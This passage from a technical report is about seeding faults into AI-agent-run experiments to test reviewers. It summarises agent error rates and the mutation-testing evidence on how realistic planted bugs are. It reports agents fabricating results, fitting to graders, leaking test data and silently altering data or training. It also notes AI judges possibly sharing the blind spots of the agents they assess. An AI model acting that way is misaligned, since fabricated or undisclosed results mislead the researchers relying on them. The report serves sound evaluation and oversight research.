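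These percentages cannot serve as an error mix because they are not shares of a single total. They add up to well over 100% across the design, implementation, execution and conclusion phases. Kon and colleagues also list tensor errors at 3.2%, but as execution failures, so the figure doesn't measure how often code with a wrong tensor shape runs without failing.

*FIRE-Bench* found, by contrast, that most failures came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer from writing or running the code. Its tasks mostly concerned the behaviour of language models, and agents started from a research question alone. The tasks excluded large-scale model training, so agents had little opportunity to make errors in training code. The benchmark also uses the original study as its reference, so a different but valid experiment can count against an agent, though the paper found that this was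 rare.

The contrast with Kon and colleagues' results may partly reflect better models, but the tasks and time limits also differed. An organizer should look for a study whose tasks resemble the experiments under review. For reproductions on a tight budget, the planted errors should include more shortened training and unfinished comparisons, and for open-ended research, more tests that do not address the research question.

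### Matching the findings to plantable flaws

The table groups the findings by the flaw that someone could plant in an experiment. It leaves out most problems that exist only in a report's wording, such as exaggerated claims.

| Flaw to plant | Evidence from agents' work | Where the categories differ |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the described method is missing or replaced | Fei and colleagues: 72.1% of runs; Yu and colleagues: 5 of 30; Kon and colleagues: 39.7% of implementation failures | Yu and colleagues' count includes baselines that never ran; Kon and colleagues' includes unfinished code |
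| The test contains its own answer | Fei and colleagues: 69.0% of runs | Includes other shortcuts as well as synthetic data |
| Wrong or substituted metric | Fei and colleagues: 68.1% of runs; Luo and colleagues: 16 of 40 runs of one system used neither requested metric | Only Luo and colleagues told the agents exactly which metrics to consider |
| Missing or handicapped baseline | Fei and colleagues: 46.8% of runs; Yu and colleagues: at least 2 of 30 | Fei and colleagues include missing ablations |
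| Undisclosed change to data or training | Luo and colleagues: data changed in 7 of 40 runs, not always disclosed; Yu and colleagues: procedure altered in 6 of 30 | The first count covers only data; the second also covers training and evaluation settings |
| Test examples used in training | Luo and colleagues: none detected in 40 runs; Fei and colleagues: part of a category found in 10.1% | Fei and colleagues combine this with grader-fitting and cherry-picking |
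| Results selected by test score | Luo and colleagues: both systems' selection steps favoured high test scores; Fei and colleagues: part of the same 10.1% | Luo and colleagues tested the selection step separately, so they give no rate for complete runs |
| Silent shape or unit error | Fei and colleagues: individual cases; no overall rate | These cases fall under several patterns; Kon and colleagues' tensor errors are failures of execution |

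The five relevant patterns in Fei and colleagues' data can provide a rough mix of bugs to plant. Of their 2,129 combined hits, about 27% are method departures, 26% circular tests, 26% wrong metrics, 18% weak baselines and 4% leakage. Following these shares would mean planting roughly seven method departures for every leak.

This is only a starting point, because one hit can cover several errors of the same kind. If a typical leaky run contains three leaks and a typical run with a wrong metric contains one, the hits understate leakage relative to wrong metrics by a factor of three. The five patterns also overlap. A test on synthetic data may be both circular and a departure from the described method, and the judge could record both. Organizers can correct the proportions later by reweighting if they have planted enough bugs of each kind.

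### How the search shapes the counts

All of these studies count only detected errors. Fei and colleagues' judge could run code, but it was told to repeat calculations selectively and only when that took little compute. It could easily compare a report with a results file on disk, but it was less likely to find a small bug that only retraining a model would reveal. Discrepancies between files may appear more common than subtle coding errors partly because they are easier to document.

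The judge also had to meet a quota, which an automated checker enforced. The checker normally required at least 28 problems per run, including ten in the execution stage, though the threshold was lower for runs with little to examine. If a write-up fell short, the judge had to try again and find at least five more problems. This prevents superficial audits, but even a good run would usually end up with a long list. The later labelling step could leave a problem without a pattern, which reduces the quota's effect on the hits but doesn't eliminate it.

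The error counts partly reflect what the judge was instructed to look for. One rule was not to give agents credit for admitting a flaw that they did not fix, and admitting a flaw without fixing it is the most common pattern in the results. On tasks with a scoring service, the most important check was for grader-fitting, which the judge had to write about separately. The judge had no comparable rule for wrong array shapes.

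The judge's mistakes matter most for rare patterns. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%: where the experts saw no instance of a pattern in a run, the judge reported one about 4% of the time. Suppose that this rate, and the judge's 80.7% chance of finding a real instance, applied equally to every pattern. If t is the true share of runs with leakage, then

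0.101 = 0.807 × t + 0.043 × (1 − t),

which gives t ≈ 7.6%. About four in ten of the leakage hits would be false alarms. The same calculation would raise the share of runs with method departures from 72% to 89%. Fei and colleagues do not report agreement for each pattern, so the real corrections could be quite different. But the leakage count is clearly too uncertain to justify planting exactly one leak in every ten experiments.

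Other studies' methods also affect which errors they report. Yu and colleagues categorized failures by searching the verification results for phrases such as "from scratch" and "time budget", so a problem described in other words could end up in the wrong category or in none. Kon and colleagues used a language model to compare agents' work with the original researchers' solution. This comparison makes omissions easy to spot but is less suited to finding errors that the original researchers also made.

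AI judges may also share blind spots with the agents they assess. Fei and colleagues used a Claude model as the judge, and the agent with the fewest hits was also a Claude model. It had 1,396 hits, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had the most, at 1,818. The Claude agent may simply have done better research, and the comparison with human experts offers some reassurance. But the published agreement figures do not show whether the judge was equally accurate for every model.

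The subject matter is another reason for caution, because the high rate of circular validation might fall considerably in a sample made up only of machine learning experiments. Many of Fei and colleagues' tasks use machine learning, but others concern subjects such as the lymphatic system or a consistent vocabulary for food addiction. An agent without a laboratory may use simulated data to answer questions about these subjects, whereas a machine learning researcher would download a standard dataset.

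Some errors vary in frequency between models much more than others. In Fei and colleagues' study, circular validation and wrong metrics each appeared in 64 to 74 of the 100 runs by each model. Fabricated results appeared in three runs each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Leakage and grader-fitting ranged from two runs for GPT-5 mini to 17 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An organizer can reuse the rates for circular validation and wrong metrics for another model with some confidence, but should recheck the rates for fabrication and leakage whenever the agent under review changes.

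## Whether small artificial edits can stand in for real faults

Once an organizer has decided which errors to plant, the easiest way to make them is to have a program edit the code by fixed rules. Software testers have done this since the late 1970s and call it mutation testing. Several groups have compared the edits with real faults (the testers' word for errors in code). Such edits are good at exposing gaps in a set of tests, but they seldom look like the mistakes people make. Nearly all the evidence for them also comes from tests that run the code, whereas a reviewer usually reads it.

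### Mutants of a five-line function

Training usually makes many passes over the data, called epochs, and researchers often keep the version of the model that had the lowest loss on the validation data. This Python function takes the list of losses and returns the number of the best epoch, counting from 0:

```
def best_epoch(losses):
    best = 0
    for i in range(0, len(losses)):
        if losses[i] < losses[best]: best = i
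    return best
```

A mutation operator is a rule for making one small edit, such as replacing a comparison, changing a constant or deleting a statement. Each edited copy of the program is a mutant. The table shows what five mutants return in two tests.

| Mutant | Edit | Test 1: losses 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 (correct answer 1) | Test 2: losses 0.5, 0.5 (correct answer 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `<` becomes `>` | 0, wrong | 0 |
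| B | `<` becomes `<=` | 1 | 1, wrong |
| C | `best = 0` becomes `best = 1` | 1 | 1, wrong |
| D | delete `best = i` | 0, wrong | 0 |
| E | `range(0, …)` becomes `range(1, …)` | 1 | 0 |

A test kills a mutant if the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. The first test kills A and D, while B, C and E survive. A surviving mutant can reveal behavior the tests do not check. For example, when two epochs tie, the original function returns the earlier one and B returns the later one, but the first test contains no tie. The second test kills B and C.

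Mutant E survives every possible test. Its only effect is to skip comparing the first loss with itself, which never changes the answer. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and they exclude such mutants from the mutation score when they can identify them:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

The first test alone scores 2/4, or 50%, and the two tests together score 100%. No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, so many studies leave them in the total, which would lower the scores here to 40% and 80%.

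Even tests with a perfect score miss some errors. Both tests of this function would still pass if the experiment gave it losses from the test set instead of the validation set. The function would then choose the epoch that happens to do best on the test set, and the experiment would report too good a result.

### The competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed mutation testing based on two assumptions, one of which was that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct". *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) gave a formal version, known as the competent programmer hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, either a program behaves as intended or some program close to it does. The tester decides which programs count as close. The hypothesis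 covers only programs written by a competent programmer with "a good understanding of the task to be performed".

The other assumption, the coupling effect, is that if test data can distinguish a correct program from every version with only simple errors, the data are "so sensitive" that they also distinguish it from versions with more complex errors.

The competent programmer hypothesis is about what mistakes look like and the coupling effect is about which tests catch them, so either can hold without the other. For example, a programmer might write a wrong thirty-line version of `best_epoch` that resembles no mutant, and the two tests above might still catch it.

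Mutants C and D show how coupling could fail. Making both edits produces a function that always returns 1. The first test kills D, but the combined version passes it because the changed constant happens to give the right answer. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce call this fault masking in *The Theory of Composite Faults*. The second test, already needed to kill B and C, also kills the combination. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that tests that kill individual mutants usually kill their combinations too.

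DeMillo and colleagues saw no hope of proving the coupling effect for programs in general. *Hints on Test Data Selection* instead supports it with trials on Fortran programs, in which tests that killed the simple mutants also killed more than 22,000 mutants with several edits each.

Budd and colleagues proved that small edits can stand in for other faults in a very restricted kind of program, the decision table. Each rule in the table lists which conditions must be true, which must be false and which do not matter, and gives the actions to take. A mutant changes one "does not matter" to "true" or "false". With 20 yes-or-no conditions and ten rules, there are over a million possible inputs but at most 400 mutants. Under certain assumptions, tests that kill all the non-equivalent mutants also distinguish the table from every other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently.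 One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. The researchers also constructed a pair of tables that violate this assumption and treat one input differently. The tests that kill every mutant of the first table do not detect this difference.

### Coupling in real software

For ordinary programs, the evidence has to come from real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) searched the version histories of five open-source Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They found 1,179 changes that looked like bug fixes, and from these kept 357 faults that they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes.

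For each fault, they ran the developers' tests on mutants of the corrected code, with and without a test that exposed the fault. If adding that test killed at least one more mutant, they counted the fault as coupled. They manually examined the faults for which it killed no additional mutants.

| Result | Faults | Share | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 73% | |
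| Needs a stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | 7% | Two arguments in the wrong order |
| Needs a new operator | 7 | 2% | A missing call that would have escaped special characters in text for a web page |
| No suitable operator | 63 | 18% | An incorrect algorithm (37 of the 63) |

Other faults in the last group included a call to the wrong one of two similar functions, which computed a percentage and a cumulative percentage. A small edit could easily make that swap, but an operator that replaced every name with every possible alternative would produce too many mutants to manage.

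Some of the coupling occurred because the new test ran more code. A test that reaches lines no earlier test had reached will often kill mutants there, whatever it was written for. Of the 222 added tests that reached new lines, 94% killed additional mutants, with an average of 28 each. Of the 258 that reached no new lines, 59% did, with an average of two.

Developers also wrote these tests to expose faults they already knew about, so the 73% means that a test aimed at a real fault usually kills some mutant as well. A tester who relies on mutants needs the reverse to be true, that tests good at killing mutants also catch undiscovered faults.

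A second experiment by Just and colleagues gives better evidence on whether mutants can stand in for real faults. They automatically generated 35,141 sets of tests, using tools that had no information about the fault, and compared sets that caught a fault with sets that missed it. To remove the advantage of running more code, they counted only mutants in code that both sets ran. The estimated probability that the set that caught the fault had the higher mutation score was 66% to 81%, depending on the program. A probability of 50% would mean no relationship. Mutation scores are therefore informative about real faults, but the set that misses the fault often has the higher score.

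The share of faults with a coupled mutant is also a poor guide to whether a mutant picked at random is coupled to a fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, using the number of failing tests and the reasons for failure. About 51% of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. An organizer who plants mutants at random would therefore mostly plant ones that are not strongly coupled to a real fault.

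### How developers at Google came to anticipate mutants

When a developer at Google submits a change for review, a tool makes mutants of the changed lines and shows some that the tests fail to detect, at most one per line and seven per file. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly 15 million mutants from six years of this practice in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*

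They also took 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed and generated every mutant their operators allowed in the affected lines. For 1,043 of the bugs, or about 70%, they found a coupled mutant, meaning one that survived the tests that existed alongside the bug but was killed by the tests that came with the fix. If the tool had shown that mutant when the developer introduced the bug, the developer might have written a test that exposed both. The analysis cannot rule out that the developer would instead have written a test that killed the mutant and missed the bug.

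The researchers examined 50 of the uncoupled bugs by hand. Fourteen needed a stronger operator, 13 needed a new one, and no obvious operator would have worked for the other 23, which included subtle configuration changes and errors in high-level specifications. If the sample is typical, bugs with no obvious operator make up about 14% of all the bugs, close to the 18% in the Java programs. The researchers concluded that mutation testing helps developers check whether their code carries out an algorithm properly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm.

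The more often the tool had shown mutants in a file, the more test code developers changed when they next edited it (rank correlation 0.9). In projects that reported only which lines the tests ran, the correlation was slightly negative. New mutants in frequently mutated files were also less likely to survive, even before the tool had shown them to anyone. Petrović and colleagues interpret this as developers writing stronger tests in anticipation of mutants.

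This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train reviewers with planted bugs, because the practice carried over to new mutants. But those mutants came from the same five operators, which were the only ones the tool had. The study measured improvement on mutants and inferred the benefit for real bugs from the coupling result. Anyone who trains reviewers this way should therefore test them on real errors afterwards, since their scores on mutants could rise much faster than their ability to find other bugs.

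Mutants planted close together also provide less information than the same number of independent bugs. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, Google's tests killed either all of them or none. If reviewers behave similarly, ten mutants on one line provide little more information than one, and a confidence interval that treats them as ten independent bugs will be far too narrow.

### Real faults are hard to reproduce with mutation operators

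Mutants mostly do not look like real faults, and none of these coupling results requires them to. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, examined bug fixes from thousands of projects in four programming languages. A typical fault involved three or four tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a number or an operator. Changing `<` to `<=` alters only one token. The faults were seldom equivalent to anything a traditional mutation operator could produce, and the researchers concluded that the usual understanding of the competent programmer hypothesis may be wrong.

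In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) disagreed with that conclusion. They pointed out that around 40% of the issues developers label as bugs are really requests for improvements or other changes, and that bug fixes often include unrelated edits. Both problems would make faults look larger than they are. They also thought it too strict to expect a single mutation to reproduce a fault, since a program that needs three small corrections is still close to correct.

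They therefore tried to rebuild 397 real bugs through chains of mutations. The bugs came from five Java projects and were largely the same collection that Just and colleagues had assembled. Each program was represented as a syntax tree, which shows how its expressions and statements fit together. Starting from the corrected code, a search algorithm applied one mutation after another to reach the buggy version. Some bugs affected several files, so there were 471 file changes to reproduce.

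With the 11 default operators of Pitest, a popular tool, the search fully reproduced 14 of the 471 changes and made no progress on 320. The team then added five more flexible operators, including one that could replace any valid name with another. With these, the search fully reproduced 27 changes and made no progress on 97. It partly reproduced most of the rest.

The main obstacle was that the bugs contained code the operators could not add, such as a call to a function that the corrected program does not use, or an extra condition around a block. To add a call, an operator would have to choose a suitable function from all those available and a suitable place for it, and a random choice would almost never work.

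Stein and colleagues still believe their results support the competent programmer hypothesis. They doubled the length of the partial chains to estimate that 40% of the bugs would need at most four mutations and 80% at most 20. These estimates assume that the search missed about as many edits as it found, and that someone could write operators to make the missing ones. They acknowledge that their results would count strongly against a strict reading of the hypothesis, so the dispute is partly about how close to correct a program has to be. For someone planting bugs, it matters more that existing operators could exactly reproduce only 3% to 6% of the changes.

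A fault can be coupled to a mutant without resembling one. Just and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the faults they studied were coupled to a mutant, but Stein and colleagues, who studied largely the same faults, found that mutation operators could reproduce very few of them. Stein and colleagues suggest that the coupling effect may be enough for mutation testing to work, even if the mutants are unrealistic.

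Modelling the edits on actual fixes seems to improve coupling only somewhat. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes an experiment that used TBar, a template-based program repair tool, to make mutants. TBar produced 14% more fault couplings than Pitest and 3% more than Major, the tool that Just and colleagues had used. The templates might be more useful for imitating mistakes than for increasing coupling, but the coupling figures don't show whether they are.

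### From tests to reviewers

Suppose an organizer plants mutants in an AI-run experiment and a reviewer finds most of them. The organizer might reason as follows:

1. Most real faults are coupled to mutants.
2. Tests that kill more mutants therefore tend to catch more real faults.
3. This reviewer found most of the mutants.
4. The reviewer therefore probably finds most real errors.

The studies of Java programs and of Google's code support the first two steps, at least for ordinary software. The fourth step does not follow, because the first two are about tests. The argument also needs the premise that, among reviewers who have read the same code, those who find more mutants also find more real errors.

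There are good reasons to doubt that an edit which tests detect as often as a real fault will also be as easy for a reader to detect. A test runs the program and compares the output with a known answer, so two pieces of code that produce the same output get the same result, however different they look. What a reader notices depends on how the code is written. In `best_epoch`, a reader might notice at once that `>` picks the highest loss, but miss `<=` because it looks normal. If the same fault as `<=` appeared in longer, clumsier code, that reader might stop and work out what happens when two losses are equal. Ojdanic and colleagues found almost no link between similarity in text and similarity in behaviour, so it is risky to infer one kind of detection from the other.

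Another difference is that someone testing `best_epoch` can work out the correct answer in their head, for example that the second of three losses is the best. A reviewer of a research experiment usually has no such answer, since people run experiments to find out something they do not know. The reviewer has to judge whether the procedure could produce a trustworthy answer, rather than check the output.

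Mutants can be excellent targets for tests even if no programmer would make the same mistake. Killing mutant B requires a test with tied losses, and that test will catch any version of the function that handles ties wrongly, including versions that sort the list or keep a running record of the best losses. The same reasoning does not apply to readers, because a reader who spots the misplaced `<=` has found one wrong character and may be no better prepared to spot the same fault in a sorting routine.

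An experiment could directly test whether reviewers who find more mutants also find more real errors. Researchers would give many reviewers the same AI-run experiments, containing both planted mutants and real errors that an exhaustive examination had already found. They should compare the results separately for each kind of error, because skill at spotting reversed comparisons may have little to do with recognizing an unfair baseline.

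Researchers would also need to record what each reviewer read. Suppose half the reviewers look only at the main script and half open every file. The second group will probably find more mutants and more real errors because they see more of the code. This would produce a correlation even if finding mutants did not reflect a reviewer's skill. Just and colleagues faced the same problem with tests that ran more lines. They solved it by comparing sets of tests only on the code that both had covered, which would work here too.

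A strong correlation between detection rates on mutants and on real errors would justify using mutants to rank reviewers, but not to estimate what share of real errors they find. For example, three reviewers might find 90%, 80% and 70% of the mutants, but 50%, 40% and 30% of the real errors. Using mutants would then rank the reviewers correctly but overstate each one's detection rate on real errors by 40 percentage points.

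Even in software testing, rankings based on mutants can be wrong. In *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018) compared eight methods of ordering tests to reveal faults early. On average, mutants overstated the methods' performance by about 20% compared with real faults. Removing trivial and redundant mutants changed this to an understatement of about 3%. But the method that did best on mutants was not always the best on real faults, and agreement varied by program. Filtering out easy mutants may therefore correct the average difficulty without making comparisons between methods reliable.

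Planting faults by hand does not guarantee realistic difficulty. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that mutants, which are programs with small artificial edits, behaved much like real faults under testing, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. But all the real faults came from a single C program of about 6,000 lines. When Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work on that program with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults.

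The evidence from tests applies more directly to a reviewer who runs code. An AI reviewer might write its own checks for every function in an experiment, and an organizer could use mutants to find which behaviours those checks miss. This would measure the checks, not the conclusions the reviewer draws from reading the report, so the organizer should score the two separately.

### Fluent code for the wrong experiment

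Budd and colleagues' definition requires both competence and a good understanding of the task. An AI agent may be competent but misunderstand what it was asked to do. If the researcher wants a program that computes f and the agent thinks the task is to compute g, its program may compute g perfectly and still be far from correct for f.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a new method trains faster than an old one. The agent runs both for 50 epochs and compares their final accuracy. Every line works as the agent intended, but the experiment does not measure speed. A correct version would train each method to a target accuracy and compare the time taken. Turning one version into the other requires rewriting the stopping rule, the measurements and the comparison. The flaw resembles the incorrect algorithms that made up the largest group of uncoupled faults in Just and colleagues' study.

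*Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) lists misunderstood requirements among the sources of error, along with faulty implementation. But the competent programmer hypothesis ignores such misunderstandings, which is a reasonable simplification when a programmer works from a detailed specification. It is harder to justify for agents that design their own experiments, given how often Fei and colleagues found code that departed from the described method or a metric that did not fit the question.

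Tests may not help, because the agent often writes those too. If the tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the program, they will check for the wrong behavior. They can then pass on the original program and kill every mutant even though the experiment answers the wrong question. In the Java projects, developers who added a test for a fault already knew what the program should have done. A reviewer of an agent's work has to get that knowledge from the researcher's question.

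Some serious research errors are tiny in the code. Changing one variable name may be enough to make a program choose the best epoch by test loss instead of validation loss, which invalidates its result. Stein and colleagues' operator for replacing names could make this edit, and their search used it more often than any other except deleting function calls. Petrović and colleagues also found a fair number of wrong names among the uncoupled bugs they examined, but noted that operators for names can easily quadruple the number of mutants. Most of those swaps would be pointless or crash the program, so someone planting this error has to know what the two variables contain to choose the right one.

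Researchers therefore need to measure how well the hypothesis fits AI agents for each kind of error. Using Stein and colleagues' method, they could collect agents' faulty experiments along with corrected versions, and search for the shortest chain of edits that turns each corrected version back into the faulty one. A mutation tool could plant similar errors with little effort when the chain is short and uses only standard operators, but someone would have to redesign part of the experiment when no chain exists.

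## Coupling when the program is a trained model

The coupling results for Java rely on a program giving the same output every time it runs, so that a test either kills a mutant or does not. This assumption fails for neural networks because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values, and the training examples usually arrive in random order. Researchers have therefore replaced yes-or-no killing with probabilities. Their measurements show that edits made before training resemble real faults more closely than edits to a finished model do, but the resemblance is modest. The real faults in these comparisons are mostly poor training settings, not leakage, wrong metrics or weak baselines.

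### Killing a mutant some of the time

Suppose a researcher trains the same digit classifier twice. Both models label 98% of the test images correctly, but only the first labels a certain image correctly. By the classical definition, that image counts as killing a mutant, even though nobody changed the code. A real fault can also make the model fail on an image in only some runs, so a single run is not enough to tell whether the image detects the fault.

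Panichella and Liem (2021) point out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that the assumptions behind mutation testing are also hard to apply to trained models. The competent programmer hypothesis assumes that a faulty program is close to a correct one, but nobody expects a classifier to pass every test. The coupling effect depends on a distinction between simple and complex faults, but retraining can change a model substantially without any edit.

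Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, deal with chance by training every version of a program several times. They train the correct program n times and the changed program n times, and pair the resulting models. For each pair i and test input t,

KI_i(t) = 1 if the correct program's model classifies t correctly and the changed program's model does not, and 0 otherwise.

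The killing probability is the share of pairs in which this happens:

KP(t) = (KI_1(t) + … + KI_n(t)) / n.

They calculate this probability for a mutant M and for a real fault F in the same program, then compare the two in two ways. Coupling strength is the extent to which inputs that kill the mutant also detect the fault:

CS = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ KP_M(t).

Intersection over union, or overlap, also counts what the mutant misses:

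IoU = Σ min(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)) / Σ max(KP_M(t), KP_F(t)).

Both sums run over all test inputs, and both measures go from 0 to 1. Here is an example with three inputs and five runs of each program:

| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

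Coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, so the mutant is fairly well coupled to the fault, and inputs that kill the mutant usually detect the fault too. Overlap is only 1.0/2.8, or 0.36, so the mutant still behaves quite unlike the fault. The third input, for example, always exposes the fault but never kills the mutant.

A mild mutant can have a high coupling strength even if its failures overlap little with those of the real fault. For example, a mutant that failed only on the first input, in one run out of five, would have a perfect coupling strength of 1 but an overlap of 0.2/2.4, or 0.08. This may not matter for choosing test inputs, because an input that kills this mutant will also catch the fault. But overlap is the better guide to whether a planted bug behaves like a real error.

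### Edits before training and edits to finished weights

Researchers can make a mutant of a trained model by changing the training code or data and retraining, or by altering the model after training. *DeepMutation* (2018) proposed operators of both kinds but left open how well they imitate human faults.

DeepCrime, a tool from 2021, makes its edits before training. Its developers derived the operators from sources including a taxonomy of real faults in deep learning systems and two earlier bug studies. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), they proposed 35 operators and implemented 24. The operators can mislabel some training examples, cut the number of epochs, lower the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights) or replace the loss function. For settings with a numerical range, such as the share of data to delete, DeepCrime searches for values that produce a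 detectable but not trivial drop in performance.

DeepMutation++ alters models after training. It can add random noise to the weights, switch off a neuron, swap two neurons or duplicate a whole layer. No developer makes these mistakes directly, but the edits take far less time because nothing has to be retrained. In one comparison on a small digit classifier, DeepCrime took more than 123 hours and DeepMutation++ took less than 49 minutes.

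### A comparison with 86 real faults

Ahmed and colleagues collected 86 reproducible faults and their fixes from four public datasets. The mistake was in the training program for 67 of the faults and in the training data for the other 19. They made mutants of each fixed version with both tools and trained every model five times. They ran DeepMutation++ once with its default settings and once with a range of settings up to the most aggressive.

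| | Coupling strength | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Faults for which DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median | 56 (65%) | 64 (74%) |
| Effect size against DeepMutation++, default settings | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Effect size against DeepMutation++, varied settings | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Medians for individual DeepCrime operators | mostly above 0.5, at best about 0.6 | about 0.15 to 0.25 |

The effect size would be 1 if DeepCrime did better on every fault and 0 if neither tool had an advantage. The percentages slightly overstate DeepCrime's advantage because the researchers counted ties in its favour. For seven faults, both measures were close to zero, usually because the mutants still classified every test input correctly. The effect sizes do not depend on how ties were counted and show a clear advantage for edits made before training.

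However, DeepCrime's advantage is over a weak competitor. A typical DeepCrime mutant has an overlap of about 0.2 with the real fault, so the two mostly affect the model's predictions differently. The results were weaker still for the 19 data faults, such as missing values, outliers and duplicates. DeepCrime still did better on most of them, but overlap stayed below 0.4, and no mutant came close to a perfect match. DeepCrime's data operators delete examples, relabel them or add noise to them, which only partly imitates the problems in a real dataset.

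Some mutants do match a real fault closely. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026) found overlaps above 0.6 for many operators, and a few near 1. But no operator produced such mutants reliably, and mutants that were hard to kill were no more likely to be realistic. The researchers used three datasets to select the operator settings that most often produced mutants above the median for both realism and difficulty of killing, then tested those settings on a fourth. The selection removed 56% of the mutants but raised the share above both medians only from 22% to 27%. An organizer therefore cannot rely on an operator to produce realistic mutants. Each mutant has to be checked against a real fault, which is possible only where someone has already found one.

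### Reading an overlap of 0.2

Even a fault compared with itself would have an overlap below 1, so 1 is not a realistic target. Suppose a fault makes each test input fail in half of all trainings. If someone trained the faulty program in two sets of five runs and treated the sets as different faults, the expected overlap would be only about 0.6, purely because of chance. Measuring each real fault's overlap with itself in this way would give a fairer standard for the mutants.

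Chance can also create overlap where there is no real resemblance. In Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, the researchers trained a neural network to predict how a DeepCrime edit would change a model's weights, so that they could make the mutant without retraining. As a control, they made changes of the same size in random directions. They tested all the methods on 12 real faults in simple classifiers:

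| Method | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| Predicted weight changes | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as the predicted ones | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Random changes did almost as well as DeepCrime. Some test inputs probably lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any disturbance changes their predicted class, and these inputs will both kill mutants and detect real faults. With only 12 faults, the differences are uncertain, and only the advantage of the predicted changes over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. Still, a low overlap may come more from fragile inputs than from the mutant imitating the fault.

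A difference in severity also limits overlap. If a real fault causes 100 failures and a mutant causes 10, their overlap cannot exceed 0.1, even if the real fault also causes all ten of the mutant's failures. In four of the 12 cases, the real fault caused roughly 4 to 120 times as many failures as DeepCrime's mutants. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that this is a selection effect, because people are more likely to notice and report faults with visible consequences. If so, mild mutants score low because they differ from reported faults, though they may be closer to unreported ones. Silent errors in agents' experiments would often go unreported.

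Even a high overlap would not show that a mutant and a fault have the same cause. For example, training for too few epochs and setting the learning rate too low can both leave a model undertrained and failing on the same images. A reviewer who reruns the experiment would see similar symptoms in both cases, even though the mistake in the code is different.

### How real the real faults are

All of these comparisons need real faults. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five public collections, in which most faults come from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Of the 490 faults, 305 were suitable for analysis. The researchers checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original source, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15%, met all four conditions.

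In one case, a programmer asked why a digit classifier was only 10% accurate. The accepted answer pointed out that the code rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, probably because of a typo. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's version of the fix also changed the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the activation functions of two layers, which transform the layers' outputs. Nobody in the discussion had suggested either change. A mutant that resembles this "real" fault would partly resemble changes the benchmark's creators added.

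The realism study took 67 of its 86 faults from three of these collections. Jahangirova and colleagues analysed 142 faults from those three and found that 42 met all the conditions. Unless the study's selection favoured faithful copies, most of its program faults probably differ in some way from the original mistakes. Two of the collections also draw heavily on the same forum posts, so the 86 faults provide less evidence than 86 independent faults would.

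Jahangirova and colleagues also compared each fault with DeepCrime's list of operators. Existing operators could reproduce 62 of the 305 faults, or 20%. This figure assumes that operators can be combined, but DeepCrime makes only one edit at a time, and 38% of the faults involve more than one. Two collections of faults, however, lower the figure. One contains nearly half of the 305 faults and is devoted to tensor shapes, for which there are no operators. The other contains 21 faults and uses a framework that DeepCrime does not support. Without these two collections, the share rises to 43%.

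Combined faults may be harder for reviewers to identify than single ones. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, a much older model than today's best, to list the likely faults in training programs. It named every fault in 13 DeepCrime mutants, but on average only 62% of the faults in nine real cases, which had a mean of 2.67 faults each. Three of four specialized debugging tools also did worse on the real cases, and the fourth did about equally well on both. Combined faults cannot fully explain GPT-4's lower score on the real cases, because it almost always missed the fault in one where only the learning rate was wrong.

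The real gap may be smaller than these figures. One of the nine real cases is the digit classifier with the typo, and its answer key included the added changes to the activation functions and batch size. GPT-4 therefore lost marks for not reporting faults that the original programmer may never have made. When Kim and colleagues also accepted other fixes that worked equally well, the share for real cases rose to 79%. The result agrees with the earlier evidence that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, but nine cases with a disputed answer key are not enough to measure the difference.

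### The program under test

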